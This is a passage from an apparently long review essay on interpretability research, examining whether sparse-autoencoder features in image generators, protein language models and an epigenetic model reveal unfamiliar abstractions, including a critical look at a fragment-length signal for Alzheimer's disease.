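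A researcher who found a similar direction in a large model might mistake it for an abstraction that people lack, when it was an artifact of giving the model inputs unlike any in its training.

On SDXL, the model from which SDXL Turbo derives, a step along a discovered direction changed the picture about three times as much as a random step of the same length, by a measure of perceived difference. For FLUX.1, the directions included styles of car, breeds of dog and a view of a person from behind. Nobody specified these in advance, but they are all familiar. Skierś and colleagues report that some directions had no clear interpretation. These typically changed almost nothing or produced chaotic textures, and neither suggests a consistent variation that people lack a word for. But the study's 40 human evaluators judged qualities such as diversity and creativity, which would not show whether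 people could predict what a direction does to a new picture.

In *CASL*, He and colleagues start from a human concept and look for the features that match it. They argue that the usual way to label features, by looking at the inputs that activate them most, works better for words than for pictures. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so it is unclear which feature should be labelled "smiling". They first trained an ordinary SAE on the activations of diffusion models that draw faces, animals or churches. They then trained a linear map from the SAE's coefficients to a change in the activations. The training rewarded changes that moved the picture toward a description such as "smiling", as judged by CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. They took the features with the largest weights in this map as the features for that concept.

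The researchers tested the result by dividing the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change for unrelated attributes. *CASL* reached 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for the best of five image-editing methods. Its lead was much smaller for beards (2.16 against 2.06) and big noses (1.06 against 1.04), and the scores varied a lot between pictures. A ratio of 1.06 means that making a nose bigger changed the scores for unrelated attributes, on average, by nearly as much as the score for big noses. Even with labels to guide them, the researchers did not find a variable for every familiar concept that changed that concept and little else.

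*CASL* can find only concepts that people have already named, because its search begins with a name. *ELROND* can find unnamed concepts, but it examines one word at a time, and its gradients leave out any difference between two pictures that the prompt cannot control. On large models, the researchers collected gradients only at the highest noise level, where the overall layout takes shape, so variations in fine detail may also be missing.

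*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an unsupervised dictionary with text search. It summarises each feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and uses another network to find the feature whose patches best match a request such as "red dress". Subtracting the code for "dress" from the code for "red dress" before the search gave better results, because it stopped the search from returning features for dresses in general. Steering with the single best match achieved up to 86 percent of the gain from a direction computed from the finished target picture, although the researchers chose the most favourable steering strength for each case. A text search might never return a consistent feature that no phrase describes.

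### Concepts that generators leave out

SAEs can also help find surprises in a generator's output. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared real pictures with generated ones to find what generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and gave the captions to four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They ran the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, an image-recognition network that learned without labels, and then through an SAE they had trained on DINOv2's features. The SAE had 32,000 features of its own, which they call concepts.

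For each concept $k$, they subtracted its average activation in the real pictures from its average in the generated ones. Calling this difference $d_k$, they computed

$$\delta(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_k}},$$

which is 0.5 when the averages are equal. They call a concept suppressed if $\delta(k)$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on the scale of the SAE's activations. Doubling every activation would push more concepts past them without changing a single picture.

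Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds, and all four generators drew overly dark shadows under animals. For all four, the distribution of differences had a longer tail on the suppressed side. The profiles of the two versions of Stable Diffusion were similar (a correlation of 0.82), while version 1.5 correlated less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show larger differences, so a lack of training examples probably explains many of them.

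Probably no one would have put DVD discs on a list of things to check, so the search is a good example of an unsupervised method finding something unanticipated. However, the published examples all have plain names, and the researchers could hardly have chosen examples they could not describe.

The study also does not examine the generators' internal variables. Its concepts come from DINOv2 and the SAE, so a generator might have a feature for bird feeders and still rarely draw one. The caption may also explain a missing feeder. If a photograph of a robin on a feeder has the caption "robin in winter", a generator can follow the caption without drawing the feeder. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions account for some of the differences between individual pictures, and that their method misses any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly.

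### Pictures between the names

Some pictures from image generators are very hard to name. In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram collected many of them. He moved through the 2,304-dimensional space of codes that guide an image generator, starting from the code for "a cat in a party hat". Pictures near the start still show cats. Further out they become strange, sometimes with a hat but no cat, and beyond that they are mostly abstract patterns. Wolfram describes the named concepts as small islands in a vast "interconcept space", and estimates that one island takes up about $2^{-2000}$ of the volume.

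The pictures illustrate how much a generator can produce that people have no words for, but they are not evidence that it has learned unfamiliar abstractions, because an abstraction has to cover many inputs and each picture comes from a single point. Many of the points are also far from any code that a caption would produce, so the pictures may only show how the network responds to unusual inputs, as with the two extra directions for circles.

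The tiny volume is mostly a matter of geometry. In 2,304 dimensions, a ball with 55 percent of the radius of another has

$$0.55^{2304} \approx 2^{-2000}$$

of its volume. An island that reaches more than halfway to the edge in every direction would therefore still look vanishingly small by this measure.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Critics of SAEs point out that SAEs also produce readable features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This can happen because a random layer still preserves much of the structure of its input. Patches of blue sky, for example, have similar pixels, so they often produce similar activations, and an SAE can give them a shared feature. Shabalin and colleagues similarly worry that their automatic explanations may reflect simple properties such as colour.

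Researchers can test whether training produced a feature by running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, as Chen and colleagues did with their depth probes. A feature that training produced should be missing or much weaker in the copy. Successful steering is also good evidence of training's role, since a generator with random weights draws nothing recognisable to steer. But steering shows only that the direction affects the model's output, not that the SAE divides the activations the way the model does, because many other directions also steer well, including mixtures of several features.

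A second problem is that the features depend on the SAE's settings. Skierś and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same 50,000 gradients for the word "monster", always with 32 active features per gradient.

| Features in the dictionary | Features in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

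Most of the extra capacity goes unused, but the number of features in use still grew sixfold. In a separate analysis, PCA found only 74 components for the same word, "monster". The number of ways the model can vary a monster therefore depends on the method used to count them, and so would a count of "unnamed features".

An SAE that reconstructs activations well could still easily miss an unfamiliar feature that accounts for little variance, even if that feature mattered a great deal for the picture. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion models, varying the layer, the type of SAE and how they prepared the activations. One SAE explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using 1.5 percent of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training usually brought more features into use.

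Bohacek and colleagues say that ordinary SAEs are also highly sensitive to the random seed, and they used a version that builds every dictionary direction as a weighted average of real data. This makes the dictionary more stable, but a stable method can still be wrong. Stability is also easier to achieve for a space than for the directions in it. When Skierś and colleagues repeated their PCA on separate sets of pictures, about 93 percent of the space was the same, but this doesn't show which directions within the space are the natural ones. The same difficulty arose with the size and brightness of the squares. A claim about a particular unnamed feature would be much stronger if the feature reappeared with new seeds and larger dictionaries.

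Readable examples can also mislead. The pictures that activate a feature most strongly may share something that is missing from the many pictures that activate it moderately. Even when the description is accurate, the feature may affect the picture differently than the description suggests, as with the pavilions in SDXL Turbo. Xu and colleagues distinguish between what activates a feature and what its direction adds to the picture. They found that edits that matched the request better did not reliably cause less change elsewhere. For one feature, doubling the strength brought the picture no closer to the request but nearly doubled the change outside the target area.

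A feature may also be familiar even if people can't make sense of its examples. Surkov and colleagues ranked pictures by a feature's average activation over the whole picture, which favours pictures where the feature covers a large area. The examples for a small, precise detail could therefore be confusing, while close-up patches might make the feature obvious. Before calling a feature unfamiliar, researchers should show people examples from its whole range of activation, at several scales, and ask them to predict where it will be active in new pictures.

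## Features without a known annotation in protein and genome models

Researchers usually interpret an image feature by looking at examples of it, and if the examples make no sense to them, they have few other ways to work out what it means. Catalogues of protein annotations are incomplete, so a protein model's feature without a label may correspond to something real that nobody has studied. Such features are easier to check than image features. If researchers guess that one marks a binding site, they can change the amino acids there and measure whether the protein still binds.

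### What the models learn and what the labels record

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines the protein's function. Biologists write each amino acid as a letter, so a protein language model can treat a protein as a string of tokens. Most of the work on unlabelled protein features has used ESM-2, a family of masked-token models from Meta. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) explain in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that the training program hides about 15 percent of the amino acids and the model learns to predict them. The model is given no information about shape or function.

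Labels usually come from Swiss-Prot, which *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) describes as the manually curated part of the UniProt protein database. A Swiss-Prot annotation can identify a stretch of a protein as a zinc finger (a small fold that holds a zinc ion), or an amino acid as part of an enzyme's active site, where the reaction takes place. Curators take this information from experiments and the scientific literature.

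These catalogues cover only a small part of biology. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that fewer than 300,000 of the estimated $10^{12}$ to $10^{14}$ microbial proteins on Earth have a curated enzyme class. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is strange.

### Matching features to annotations

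In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons each. Each SAE had 10,240 features. They compared every feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

The usual score for such a comparison combines two numbers. Precision $P$ is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that have the annotation. Recall $R$ is the share of the annotated amino acids that activate the feature. The F1 score is

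$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The F1 score works badly when a feature is more specific than the label. One feature is active on two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is part of some enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, its precision was perfect. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long and the feature is inactive on nearly all of them, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score only about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall as the share of annotated domains in which a feature is active at least once. This feature was active in every one, so its adjusted recall and F1 score were both 1.

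The adjustment is reasonable but generous. The feature gets full credit for "tyrosine recombinase domain" although it responds to about 1 percent of the domain. A high score shows that the feature picks out these enzymes, but not which of their properties it represents.

Simon and Zou counted a match when the score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. They ran the same analysis on ESM-2's individual neurons and on SAEs they trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. The table gives the highest numbers for any layer.

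| | Matches | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled copy of ESM-2 still gave hundreds of features that each responded to a single kind of amino acid. The objection that SAEs find readable features even in untrained networks therefore applies to these simplest features, but not to the features for domains and binding sites, which depended on ESM-2's training.

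The 2,548 matches cover 143 concepts, an average of about 18 per concept. Many features share a label but respond to different things. For example, three features were labeled for TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins. One responded almost only to these receptors ($F_1 = 0.998$), while the other two responded to barrel shapes more broadly. Setlur and colleagues found four features labeled "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", each active in a different part of the domain. A familiar label can hide a more specific or more general abstraction, as Hewitt and colleagues suspected of the "sentiment neuron".

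To test whether ESM-2 uses its features, Simon and Zou chose three that respond to collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They increased the activation of these features on one glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Features that respond to any glycine changed the prediction only at the position where their activation was increased. This is good evidence that the model uses the collagen features, although Simon and Zou chose this repeating pattern because it is unusually easy to check.

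### The features without a label

Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20 percent of features across layers. The figure of 2,548 would be a quarter of the features in one layer, which would still leave most without a label. It probably counts some features more than once, because their methods section describes counting pairs of features and concepts.

Those features could represent biology that nobody has studied, known biology that Swiss-Prot records elsewhere or not at all, or artefacts of the SAE. Parsan and colleagues found that an ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters had features for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 72 to 95 for the smallest model. On this measure, the more capable model had learned more of what biologists already knew, but the count does not show whether it had also learned more that they didn't know.

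Simon and Zou next tested whether a language model could describe the features. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen features, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of proteins with different levels of activation, along with the active amino acids and Swiss-Prot's information about each protein. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then predicted from information about new proteins how strongly the feature would be active in each. The median correlation between its predictions and the measured activations was 0.72. Claude's performance was only weakly related to how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11), so features without a label were not much harder to describe.

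As with FLUX.1's features, a language model, here Claude, took the prediction test in place of a person. For a typical feature, an English description was enough to predict about half of the variance ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). A biologist with the same description and information could probably do about as well, so the feature would be unlabelled but fairly easy to explain. However, Claude may draw on more knowledge of obscure protein families than any one biologist has. The test was also easier than the clicking test that Colin and colleagues used for images, because Claude only had to predict the highest activation anywhere in the protein. This is easy if the description mentions a family of enzymes and the new protein's entry lists that family. Half of the features scored below 0.72, and any that people cannot predict are presumably in that half, along with features that mean nothing.

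One of the features Claude predicted less well responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from a repeating unit of six amino acids. Structural biologists already have a name for this structure, but it has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with unrelated functions, which may be why the feature was harder to predict.

### From a feature to a missing annotation

The clearest case of a feature revealing a gap in Swiss-Prot involves the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. One feature is active on a single conserved amino acid in this motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had the Nudix label. In the exception, the region around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs. Simon and Zou then checked InterPro, a larger database that combines several others, and found that it lists a Nudix motif in the protein,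 so the omission in Swiss-Prot was real but the motif was already recorded elsewhere.

Another feature is active next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion. Most of the proteins that activate it have no binding sites annotated in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou used the one protein with annotated sites to suggest where the binding sites in the others might be, and they say that these suggestions need further validation. Their paper includes no laboratory confirmation.

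Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, compared features with existing laboratory results. Short functional motifs often occupy several neighbouring positions, so they added a term to the SAE's loss that favours features with similar activations on nearby amino acids. ELM, the main database of such motifs, has only about 350. For each of 270 motifs in ELM, they looked for the feature that best separated amino acids inside the motif from those outside. The median score was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best of 40,960 features inflates both scores, but the comparison between the two SAEs is still informative.

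One of their features is a good candidate for an unnamed abstraction. It matched 17 different motifs, all at the C-terminus, which is one end of the protein chain. It was active in 96 percent of 320 proteins with a known motif at that end, but in only 39 percent of randomly chosen proteins. It therefore covers more than any single motif in the database, but it doesn't simply mark the end of the chain. Perhaps it responds to chain ends that have some function. If so, some of the randomly chosen proteins that activate it should have motifs nobody has recorded, and biologists could look for them by altering those ends.

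Hou and colleagues also showed that features can be useful before anyone has named them. They used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein's stability to select 1,404 relevant features. On proteins not used for the selection, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with 0.44 for a set that included all the features in its proteins, which were mostly natural and designed. They then used the selected features to design more stable proteins, but tested the designs only by computer. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* also reports only candidates, which are previously uncharacterised amino acids that its features suggest may stabilise nanobodies, a kind of small antibody fragment. Interpreting the features still relied heavily on experts.

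### A description for every feature

The share of features without a label depends on how researchers assign labels. ESM C is a newer family of protein models from the non-profit research organisation Biohub. Hu and colleagues, who work elsewhere, report that a system of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on the largest ESM C model. The biggest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features) and sites that bind other molecules (2,984). *RumiFold* (2026) also trained an SAE on ESM C activations, but labelled only features that passed a rule based on Swiss-Prot. Only 21.3 percent of the features passed, although it used over 9,000 annotated concepts.

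All of ESM C's features are described by one standard, but almost four fifths are unlabelled by another. The first standard is too lenient for judging what people already understand, because a language model can nearly always write a plausible description. The second is too strict, because a feature can fail it and still be easy to explain. A prediction test with biologists would be a better standard.

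The researchers chose 16,384 as the dictionary size, although Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents it as the number of features found. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists sizes from 8,192 to 131,072 and explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, warns that its labels for an ESM C dictionary are "held-out co-occurrence, not causal claims".

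The features transfer to a practical task. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign enzymes to 161 classes, using only the 64 most active features in each protein. It was right 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent for a classifier that used runs of three amino acids and 80.5 percent for BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar known proteins. Adding the features' strengths raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6 percent. For the 123 of 974 test enzymes where BLASTp found no similar protein, the 64-feature classifier's top five guesses included the correct class 62.1 percent of the time.

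In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed a whole class of enzymes from the classifier's training data and had it predict which of seven broad types of reaction those enzymes carry out. The classifier was right 47.7 percent of the time using the features, compared with 26.6 percent using runs of three amino acids. This is evidence of transfer, but the most informative features had familiar descriptions, such as the arrangement of amino acids that lets many enzymes split molecules with water. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. They selected these groups by searching for keywords in existing domain annotations, so the features did not produce the list, and it has not yet been tested experimentally.

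### Can geometry explain the rest?

Setlur and colleagues tried to explain features by the protein's shape instead of its catalogue entry. For each amino acid, they computed 44 numbers from a window of 21 positions, mainly describing how the chain bends and twists there and what lies nearby. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active. To judge significance, they compared the classifier's score with scores obtained after shuffling the active positions within each protein.

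The predictions were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing scores about 0.01, because a typical feature is active on about 1 percent of the amino acids in a protein.

| Layer of ESM-2 | Features significantly related to geometry | Share of those scoring above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 8.1% |

Almost every feature is related to geometry, but most only weakly. Even in layer 4, only about 17 percent of features were both significant and above 0.3. The rest may respond to something these 44 numbers do not measure, such as chemistry or a shape that extends beyond the window. A few features with no accurate database label had a good geometric explanation, so better tools made some unreadable features readable, as the opacity reading predicts.

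Some of these explanations also worked for proteins that biologists have not characterised. Of the 10,240 features in layer 6, 420 had a median score above 0.5 on protein families known only from DNA in environmental samples. When Setlur and colleagues removed individual features, ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch each other changed as expected. The results could be somewhat circular because most of the protein structures came from AlphaFold, another AI system, rather than from experiments. A small check against experimentally determined structures supported the results.

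### Co-evolution or physics

A common objection is that protein language models have not learned how proteins fold. Zhang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Parsan and colleagues, argue that the models predict structure mainly by storing and looking up patterns of co-evolution, not by learning the physics of folding.

Suppose that two positions far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds. In half of its relatives, the first has a positive charge and the second a negative one, and in the other half the charges are reversed. Each position looks random by itself, but together they share

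$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = 2 \times \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

of information, so knowing one determines the other. A model can use this pattern to fill in a hidden amino acid without representing electric charge at all. A model that had learned the physics could also work out what would happen in a newly designed protein with no relatives.

This objection seems serious against calling the models general, but weaker against saying they have learned abstractions. A variable that tracks pairs of positions across thousands of different sequences still keeps what matters and discards the rest. It would be a foreseeable kind of abstraction, though, because biologists were using co-evolution to predict structure before these models existed. The enzyme results do not settle whether the models are general. Hu and colleagues withheld classes from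 their classifier, but ESM C had already trained on billions of natural sequences, which may well have included the test proteins or their close relatives.

The models also appear to represent some simple physical properties. Parsan and colleagues found a feature that correlates with how strongly an amino acid repels water. When they turned it down, ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted a shape with more of its surface exposed to water from the same input sequence. But a model could learn which amino acids share this property from where they occur in natural proteins. Tests on designed proteins with no natural relatives would be more informative, particularly if researchers could show which features the model used.

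### Unknown to the researcher

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. They are responding to evaluations of language models in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods. In one set of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using SAE features did not outperform classifiers using the original activations. Prompting worked better than SAEs for making a model talk about a chosen subject. In all these tasks, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. SAEs have done better when the researcher wants a list of possibilities, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it.

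Their argument fits the protein results well. Researchers can use a list of SAE features to find the one protein whose Nudix label is missing, though they don't need an SAE to find proteins that already have the label. Mistakes in the list are acceptable because researchers can test each suggestion separately.

However, by "unknown" Peng and colleagues mean that the researcher could not name the relevant concept beforehand, and they say that it may be well understood once the SAE has revealed it. They also define a concept by a description in ordinary language. A feature that resists description would be lost when a language model translates features into words. Their examples therefore support the claim that SAEs find concepts researchers did not anticipate, but not that they find concepts people cannot describe or predict.

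Peng and colleagues also mention Evo 2, a genome model, as a promising case for this approach, but their worked biological example comes from proteins. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used SAE features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. Genomes could be even better to search, since they include long stretches of noncoding DNA whose function, if any, is often unclear. But for the same reason, an unlabelled feature in a genome model is even weaker evidence of a new abstraction. Researchers would need the shuffled-weights control for Evo 2 as well, because DNA is full of simple repeats. They would also need an adjusted score like the one for tyrosine recombinases, since a feature that marks the edge of a gene may be active on only a few of the gene's thousands of letters.

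## An unexpected Alzheimer's signal in an epigenetic model

In most of the cases so far, researchers did not say what they expected a model to learn, which makes it hard to tell how surprising the results were. An exception is a study of Pleiades, a model of human DNA that the company Prima Mente uses to look for brain disease in blood samples. Prima Mente and Goodfire expected a classifier for Alzheimer's disease built on Pleiades to rely mainly on chemical marks on the DNA, but it relied mainly on the length of the DNA fragments.

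### What Pleiades learned without diagnoses

The chemical marks are methyl groups, which attach to the DNA letter C and help control which genes a cell uses. They are called epigenetic because they do this without changing the DNA sequence. Neurons and immune cells have different methylation patterns, so the pattern on a piece of DNA can suggest what kind of cell it came from. Dying cells release some of their DNA into the blood as short fragments called cell-free DNA.

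In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) describe three sizes of the model, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of proprietary data, each token being either a DNA letter or a mark for a methyl group. The model learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, it reconstructs cell-free DNA fragments with 83 percent of the letters correct and a 91 percent match to the original methylation.

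Neither of Pleiades' training tasks involves a diagnosis. Prima Mente trained a second network, a classifier, on diagnoses and blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been clinically diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The company kept only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades converted each fragment into a list of activations from its last layer. The classifier merged these lists into one per region, merged those into one per person, and predicted whether that person had Alzheimer's.

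Pleiades therefore learned to represent fragment length without labels, but the link between length and Alzheimer's came from supervised training. Even the unsupervised part is not very surprising, because a fragment's length is the number of letters in it, and a model that generates whole fragments probably has to track length to end them in the right place. A network with random weights might also preserve much of the information about length, and Goodfire does not report that control.

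### How the researchers found the signal

Goodfire published the analysis in January 2026 in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The researchers began with probes on the last layer. These predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately but gave less information about where in the genome it came from.

To find out which information the classifier used, they then trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' activations for cell-free DNA, and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. In its simplest form, the contribution of feature $i$ is

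$$a_i = s_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $y$ is the classifier's output. If a feature has a coefficient of 2 and raising it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.03, the slope is 0.3 and the estimated contribution is 0.6. This assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero, so removing the feature and measuring the change would be a stronger test. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, an account written for potential customers, mentions that the team also removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no figures.

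Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. They responded to length in different ways, some more specifically than others.

The researchers also examined how Pleiades represents fragment length in its activations. Reduced to three dimensions, the activations follow a smooth U-shaped curve from short fragments to long ones. The curve bends differently around certain lengths, including 147 and 167 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters). Both lengths have a known physical basis in how a cell winds its DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes. According to the 2026 paper *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs wrap around the spool and another protein holds about 20 more. The proteins protect this DNA from the enzymes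 that cut it, which makes 167 the most common length in blood.

Goodfire suggests that Pleiades may devote extra capacity to these lengths. The evidence is unclear, because the post describes 167 as a curvature minimum in one passage and a curvature peak in another. The model may also represent these lengths differently simply because they are common in its training data.

### A simple model tested on 25 people

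To test whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades' activations. They computed seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements, about 30 for every person in the training set. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training set and kept the 11 measurements it chose in at least 90 of them. A logistic regression then combined the 11 into one score per person.

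With so many candidate measurements and so few people, some will separate patients from controls by luck, and resampling the same people does not fully fix this. The important test was therefore on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the Oxford group mainly in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, though their samples may also have been collected and sequenced differently.

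The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers applied the same selection procedure to methylation statistics and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

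| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. If 12 of the 25 people were patients and 13 were controls, there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08. The interval excludes 0.5, so there is probably some signal.

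The advantage over methylation is less certain. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.23 would be 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Both models scored the same 25 people, so a paired comparison could give a clearer answer, but Goodfire doesn't report one. The increase from 0.78 to 0.84 when methylation is added is far too small to interpret with this sample.

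The methylation model used simple statistics, such as the average rate in a region, so its failure does not show that methylation is uninformative. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* (2025) describes work that used methylation to find neuron-derived DNA in blood and correctly identified every participant with Alzheimer's. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter, so length measurements may pick up some of the changes in methylation.

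Even if the AUROC is really 0.78, the simple model would be a poor diagnostic test by itself. If the scores of patients and controls follow bell curves of equal width, some cut-off would classify about 71 percent of each group correctly. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 people had Alzheimer's, the test would flag about 71 of those 100 and 261 of the other 900. Only about one in five positive results would be correct.

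By comparison, WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports over 90 percent accuracy for a test that measures proteins in the blood. That test detects amyloid plaques rather than predicting a clinical diagnosis, so the figures are not directly comparable. According to Prima Mente, the full Pleiades system also does better than the simple model. GEN reports that the system has an 89 percent success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which rises to 97 percent when protein measurements are added.

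### How surprising the finding was

Goodfire states the expectation about methylation in the same post as the result, so the post is not a record made before the result was known. But other evidence makes the expectation believable. *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2024), a review of cell-free DNA, singles out methylation as particularly promising. Prima Mente also chose its regions of the genome by their methylation, which makes sense if it hoped to use methylation as the signal. This choice should have favoured methylation over length, which makes the result more surprising.

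However, fragment length was already a popular measurement in medicine. Liu and colleagues trace the idea of using it to detect cancer to a 2012 patent, and describe later work on pregnancy and autoimmune disease. In *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020), Cui, Du and colleagues studied it in 48 people who had recently had a stroke and 20 healthy people. A researcher looking for a new blood test for Alzheimer's could reasonably have tried it without Pleiades.

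At least one group had apparently already tied Alzheimer's to fragment length, although Goodfire says the existing literature had not. The review by Liu and colleagues, which appeared four months before Goodfire's claim, describes a small difference. Patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but patients had significantly less of it at about 166 and 500 base pairs. This result seems to come from a 2020 report by Santamaria and colleagues, which the review cites. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* also mentions different fragmentation patterns in Alzheimer's, probably based on the same work. Goodfire's narrower claim, that nobody had applied fragment patterns to the disease systematically, may still be right.

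Some simple comparisons don't show the difference. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025) reports a median fragment length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, not a significant difference. This is compatible with Goodfire's result, because a change in the share of very short fragments in a few regions could leave the overall median almost unchanged.

The team therefore did not anticipate fragment length, though some others did. It is familiar in every other sense. It has a name, anyone can work it out by counting letters, and a person can learn what it means in a minute. People might find it harder to predict when each of the nine features is active, since they respond to length in different ways, but nobody seems to have tested this. The team was surprised that such a familiar measurement was relevant to this disease. Goodfire similarly describes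 the method's value as helping to decide which of many possible signals to test first.

### Sample handling and other confounds

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the diagnosis because of how the data were collected, and that its analysis cannot rule this out. This is a serious concern because fragment length is easy to alter. Liu and colleagues report that it can change with the type of blood tube and the delay before processing. In one type of tube, a delay lets white blood cells release DNA into the sample. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose 30 minutes after a meal and showed the opposite trend after two hours. If patients gave blood at a memory clinic after breakfast and controls gave it at a research centre while fasting, a classifier could learn the difference between the two visits.

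The researchers reduced this risk by ranking each person's regions against one another. If a delay shortened fragments equally everywhere, the ranks would stay the same. But DNA from white blood cells would probably affect some regions more than others, because the regions were chosen to distinguish between cell types, and ranking would not remove that uneven effect.

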